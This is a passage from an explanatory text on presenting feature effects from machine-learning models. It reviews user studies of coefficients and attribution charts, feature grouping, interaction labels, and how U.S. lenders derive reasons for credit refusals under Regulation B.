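
Being able to guess the model's predictions did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people who saw two coefficients followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without coefficients, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

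The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, tested whether people could catch an error. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment $700,000 above the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this overestimate than people who did not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country, gave the same result.

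Two further experiments suggest an explanation. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing coefficients disappeared. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model, and half of them were warned about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing coefficients again led to larger errors among people who got no warning, but made no significant difference among those who did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the coefficients probably distracted people from the apartment itself. This happened with only two coefficients, so a shorter list would not have prevented it.

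They also mention that participants may have taken a minus sign in the eight-feature model for a mistake. The coefficient for the total number of rooms was negative because that number is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

### Reading longer lists

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested whether signs help people anticipate a model's output. In it, 335 people predicted the answers of classifiers with five features. One group saw no explanation, another saw unsigned attributions (with negative values set to zero), and a third saw signed attributions. People with signed attributions did clearly better than people with no explanation and slightly better than people with unsigned ones. Apart from participants who seemed to answer at random, everyone with signed attributions appeared to add up the attribution bars, often concentrating on the longest. Of the sessions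 with unsigned bars, 22 to 35 percent fitted a strategy that ignored the bars.

Adding up all the signed bars gives the classifier's answer, so the task doesn't test whether people know what happens when a feature changes. Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated participants with one to nine features and found that accuracy with signed attributions rose as the number of features increased. But the simulated participants can add any number of bars without mistakes, so real people may not improve in the same way.

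A simple bar chart seems to be enough for a dozen features. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested 546 people on the size, direction and sum of 12 contributions to a house price. Bar charts worked as well as waterfall plots, which stack the contributions from the average prediction to the final one. Force plots, which put all contributions on one line, seemed to work less well.

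*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2022) tested longer lists. Its explanations of an image classifier were weighted sums of concepts, such as whether a picture contains a bed. Some of the 125 participants saw example images instead of concepts. The others marked which concepts they saw in each picture, and software used their answers to calculate which of four classes the explanation favoured. Participants also chose their preferred length from five options between 4 and 64 concepts.

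| Concepts | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Correct class | Share preferring this length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% | 28% |
| 16 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% | 33% |
| 32 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% | 21% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still uses this limit as a design target and notes that accuracy was highest with eight. However, the accuracies differ by less than two percentage points, while individual participants varied by more than 20, and each group had only about 30 people. The case for short lists therefore rests on time, recognition and preference, and the study gives no evidence that accuracy collapses beyond some threshold.

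Longer explanations may also work better when shown in stages. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed explanations of a system's training data. Participants wrote the best critiques when the details appeared step by step, and this took about as much mental effort as reading a summary. The study did not test feature effects, but a report on them could use the same design, showing a few effects first and the rest on request.

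### Several rankings of the same features

A ranking by mean absolute Shapley value is short but doesn't show how the values vary. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) added three alternatives: the range of a feature's attributions, the range without the top and bottom 5 percent, and the share of observations in which the feature is among the top three. In a model predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, capital gains had a higher mean absolute value than weekly working hours (0.73 against 0.43), but capital gains were among the top three features for only 20 percent of people, compared with 34 percent for working hours. Capital losses ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range because of a few extreme cases.

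Okeson and colleagues showed seven machine-learning developers the usual feature ranking and then all four rankings. With the usual ranking, most described the model in terms of three to five features. The additional rankings made them less certain of their answers and helped some find outliers and suspicious data, such as diastolic blood pressures below 20. The developers had been able to see plots of the individual attributions from the start, but these had not made them cautious. Everyone saw the rankings in the same order, so some of the change may have come from spending longer with the model. Several worried about how long comparing rankings would take. None of the four statistics shows whether a feature raises or lowers predictions.

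### What a short list leaves out

The simplest way to shorten a list of attributions is to keep the k largest, but this can hide many small effects that add up. Suppose a model predicts risk from 200 features, and the five largest attributions for a patient are +3, +2, +1.5, −1 and +0.5 percentage points, which add up to +6. The other 195 features contribute −0.05 points each, or −9.75 in total. The patient's predicted risk is therefore 3.75 points below average, although four of the five listed features raise it.

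An extra row for "195 other features: −9.75" would correct the total. The row should give positive and negative subtotals, because large effects can cancel and leave a remainder near zero. Readers can also use the subtotals to check whether the listed features determine the sign of the total. They do if the absolute value of their sum is larger than the sum of the hidden attributions' absolute values. In this example, 6 is less than 9.75, so they do not.

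### Grouping related features

Grouping shortens the list without dropping anything. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2026), in *The most important features in generalized additive models*, define the importance of a group in an additive model as

group importance = average over observations of | sum of the curves of the group's features |

The calculation requires only the trained model's curves, so an analyst can try different groups, including overlapping ones, without retraining.

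Adding the signed effects of a group's features before taking the absolute value reveals signals that correlated features share. When Bosschieter and colleagues gave an explainable boosting machine two copies of the same feature, each copy received half of the effect, and the group's importance was twice that of either copy. They found a similar pattern in a model of depressive symptoms, trained on 1,396 visits by 521 adolescents, after sorting its 154 features into nine groups. Life events and trauma formed the most important group, although only five of its features were among the top 20. Five groups were more important than the most important single feature, emotional stability.

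Opposite effects can cancel within a group. Bosschieter and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends on whether x is greater than z, so the two features have opposite effects. When x and z were highly correlated, the group was less important than either feature alone. Their realistic example is age and medication, where older patients have a higher risk and take more of a drug that lowers it. If age adds 0.8 to a patient's log-odds and the drug subtracts 0.7, a row for the group shows only +0.1. A reader could conclude that neither matters, even though stopping the drug would raise the prediction considerably.

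Taking the absolute value also removes the direction of the effect. The sum for one patient has a sign, but a group of features with different units has no natural "increase". A general statement that the group raises predictions therefore needs a definition of how its features change together.

### Shortening the model itself

A sparse model uses fewer features, so a complete list of its effects is short, but the list describes a different model from the one that uses all the features. As in the short coefficient tables discussed earlier, the effects of the remaining features also reflect those of correlated features that were left out.

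In the study of depressive symptoms, models trained on the top three groups predicted almost as well as models trained on all nine. The other six groups, including sleep and social support, noticeably influenced the full model's predictions, but they have no effect in the three-group model. A list of only the top three groups is accurate for an organisation that bases its decisions on the three-group model, but if the organisation keeps using the full model, the list is a simplification that can be wrong about individual cases.

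*Incremental XAI* (2024) describes COGAM, a method that simplifies an additive model's curves by replacing some with straight lines and reducing the bends in others. It has to balance the effort of reading the curves against the model's accuracy.

### Interactions

With 200 features, there are 19,900 pairs that might interact, and reading one number per pair would take 55 hours at ten seconds each. The number also doesn't show how two features work together. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives an example with two features that are each above 0.5 half of the time. The first model returns 1 if either feature is above 0.5, and in the prediction being explained, both are. The second model returns 1 only if both features are above 0.5, and in its prediction, only x1 is. The Shapley interaction value is −0.25 in both cases. In the first model, either feature makes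 the other unnecessary. In the second, the low value of x2 prevents x1 from having any effect.

Oh's method describes each feature's role with two effects, averaged over n background rows z:

standalone effect = f(z with xj in place of zj) − f(z)

in-context effect = f(x) − f(x with zj in place of xj)

The interaction effect is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect. All three have a sign and are in the units of the prediction. The method then assigns one of six labels:

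- Inactive: both effects are negligible.
- Standalone: the two effects are about equal.
- Amplified: the effect is stronger in context.
- Reversed: the two effects have opposite signs.
- Redundant: the effect is weaker in context, and the other features make up for at least half of the loss.
- Gated: the effect is weaker in context, and the other features do not make up for it.

For the running example, f = 2·x1 + 4·x2² + x1·x3, at the observation (1, 1, −1), the results are:

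| Feature | Standalone | In context | Interaction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | redundant |
| x2 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 0 | standalone |
| x3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | amplified |

The table separates x2, which acts independently, from x3, which matters only through x1. But the label "redundant" is misleading for x1, because the value of x3 weakens the effect of x1 and no other feature replaces it. The method assigns this label because x2 also raises the prediction. If x2 were 0, the label would change to "gated", even though x1 and x2 never interact. The rule uses the combined effect of all the other features, so this kind of error could become more common as unrelated features are added.

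In Oh's tests on trained models with known interactions, the method identified 97 to 100 percent of amplified, reversed and standalone cases, but only 74 percent of redundant and 76 percent of gated ones. The labels add information to Shapley values. On four real datasets, 45 to 57 percent of attribution pairs with nearly equal Shapley values had different labels. In a model of insurance charges, the interaction effect of smoking averaged about +$7,200 for smokers with a body mass index of 30 or more and −$8,800 for other smokers.

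#### Screening before looking at pairs

Explaining one observation takes about 3·n·p model evaluations, or 60,000 for 200 features and 100 background rows. Examining all pairs of features would take about two million more. Oh therefore ranks the features by the average absolute size of their interaction effects and examines only pairs among the top 12, which gives 66 pairs regardless of the number of features.

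Oh tested this on random forests and boosted trees with five truly interacting pairs among 10 to 200 features. Recall is the share of those pairs that a method ranked in its top five, and times are per observation:

| Features | Possible pairs | Recall with screening | Recall of TreeSHAP interaction values | Time with screening | Time for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1.3 s | 1.0 s |
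| 25 | 300 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 3.2 s | 10.4 s |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 4.0 s | 41.0 s |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 9.0 s | not run |
| 200 | 19,900 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 14.9 s | not run |

With up to 50 features, screening found as many pairs as the full search. The screening step kept all ten interacting features in every test, so the missed pairs were lost in the second step. But the test favored the method, because screening keeps 12 features and only ten interacted. With 30 interacting features, the same cutoff would exclude at least 18 of them.

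### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States have to produce short lists of this kind. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant who is refused credit is entitled to the specific principal reasons. Telling applicants only that they scored too low on the lender's scoring system is not enough. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

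A lender can derive the reasons from signed attributions in four steps:

1. Calculate the applicant's attributions relative to a baseline.
2. Keep only the features that counted against the applicant.
3. Add up features that amount to the same reason, and sort the totals by size.
4. Translate the largest, up to four, into plain words.

The second step depends on what the model predicts. Positive attributions count against the applicant if the model predicts the risk of default, but negative ones do if it predicts a credit score. Mixing up the signs would present the applicant's strengths as reasons for refusal.

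The baseline can change the reasons even for a linear model. The commentary accepts several methods, including comparison with the average of all applicants and comparison with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose that an applicant uses 70 percent of their available credit, has a five-year credit history, made three recent loan applications and earns $45,000:

| Feature and its weight in the score | Average of all applicants | Attribution | Average near the pass mark | Attribution |
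|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit used, −1 per percentage point | 40% | −30 | 60% | −10 |
| Credit history, +4 per year | 12 years | −28 | 6 years | −4 |
| Recent applications, −10 each | 1 | −20 | 1 | −20 |
| Income, +1 per $1,000 | $60,000 | −15 | $50,000 | −5 |

If the notice gives two reasons, the first comparison yields credit use and a short history, while the second yields recent applications and credit use. Both calculations are correct, but they give the applicant different ideas of what to change.

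Grouping related features has to come before sorting them. If five measures of late payment each lower the applicant's score by 6 points, each ranks below a single feature that lowers it by 10, even though together they lower it by 30. A marginal value function is also safer than a conditional one for computing Shapley values. The commentary requires the reasons to relate to factors that the system actually scored, and conditional Shapley values can attribute a lower score to a feature that the model never uses.

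Applicants also have to understand the features. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg (2026) asked people to rate features such as "credit score" on questions like whether they could easily tell a high value from a low one. A lender could use such ratings to choose features before training the model. Replacing an obscure reason with a clearer one afterwards would misstate why the decision was made.

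A few reasons may be enough for an applicant but not for an auditor. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes between predicting how a change in an application would affect the outcome and checking whether the model relied on a forbidden feature. An auditor checking for a forbidden feature needs the complete list, because a forbidden feature with a small effect would not be among the top four.

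For the first task, the applicant needs a direction, which the notice may not provide because the commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Inferring the direction from the attribution and the baseline is risky when features interact, as in the example for explanation cards. Before advising an applicant to reduce the number of accounts, for instance, the lender can rerun the model with fewer accounts and check that the score rises.
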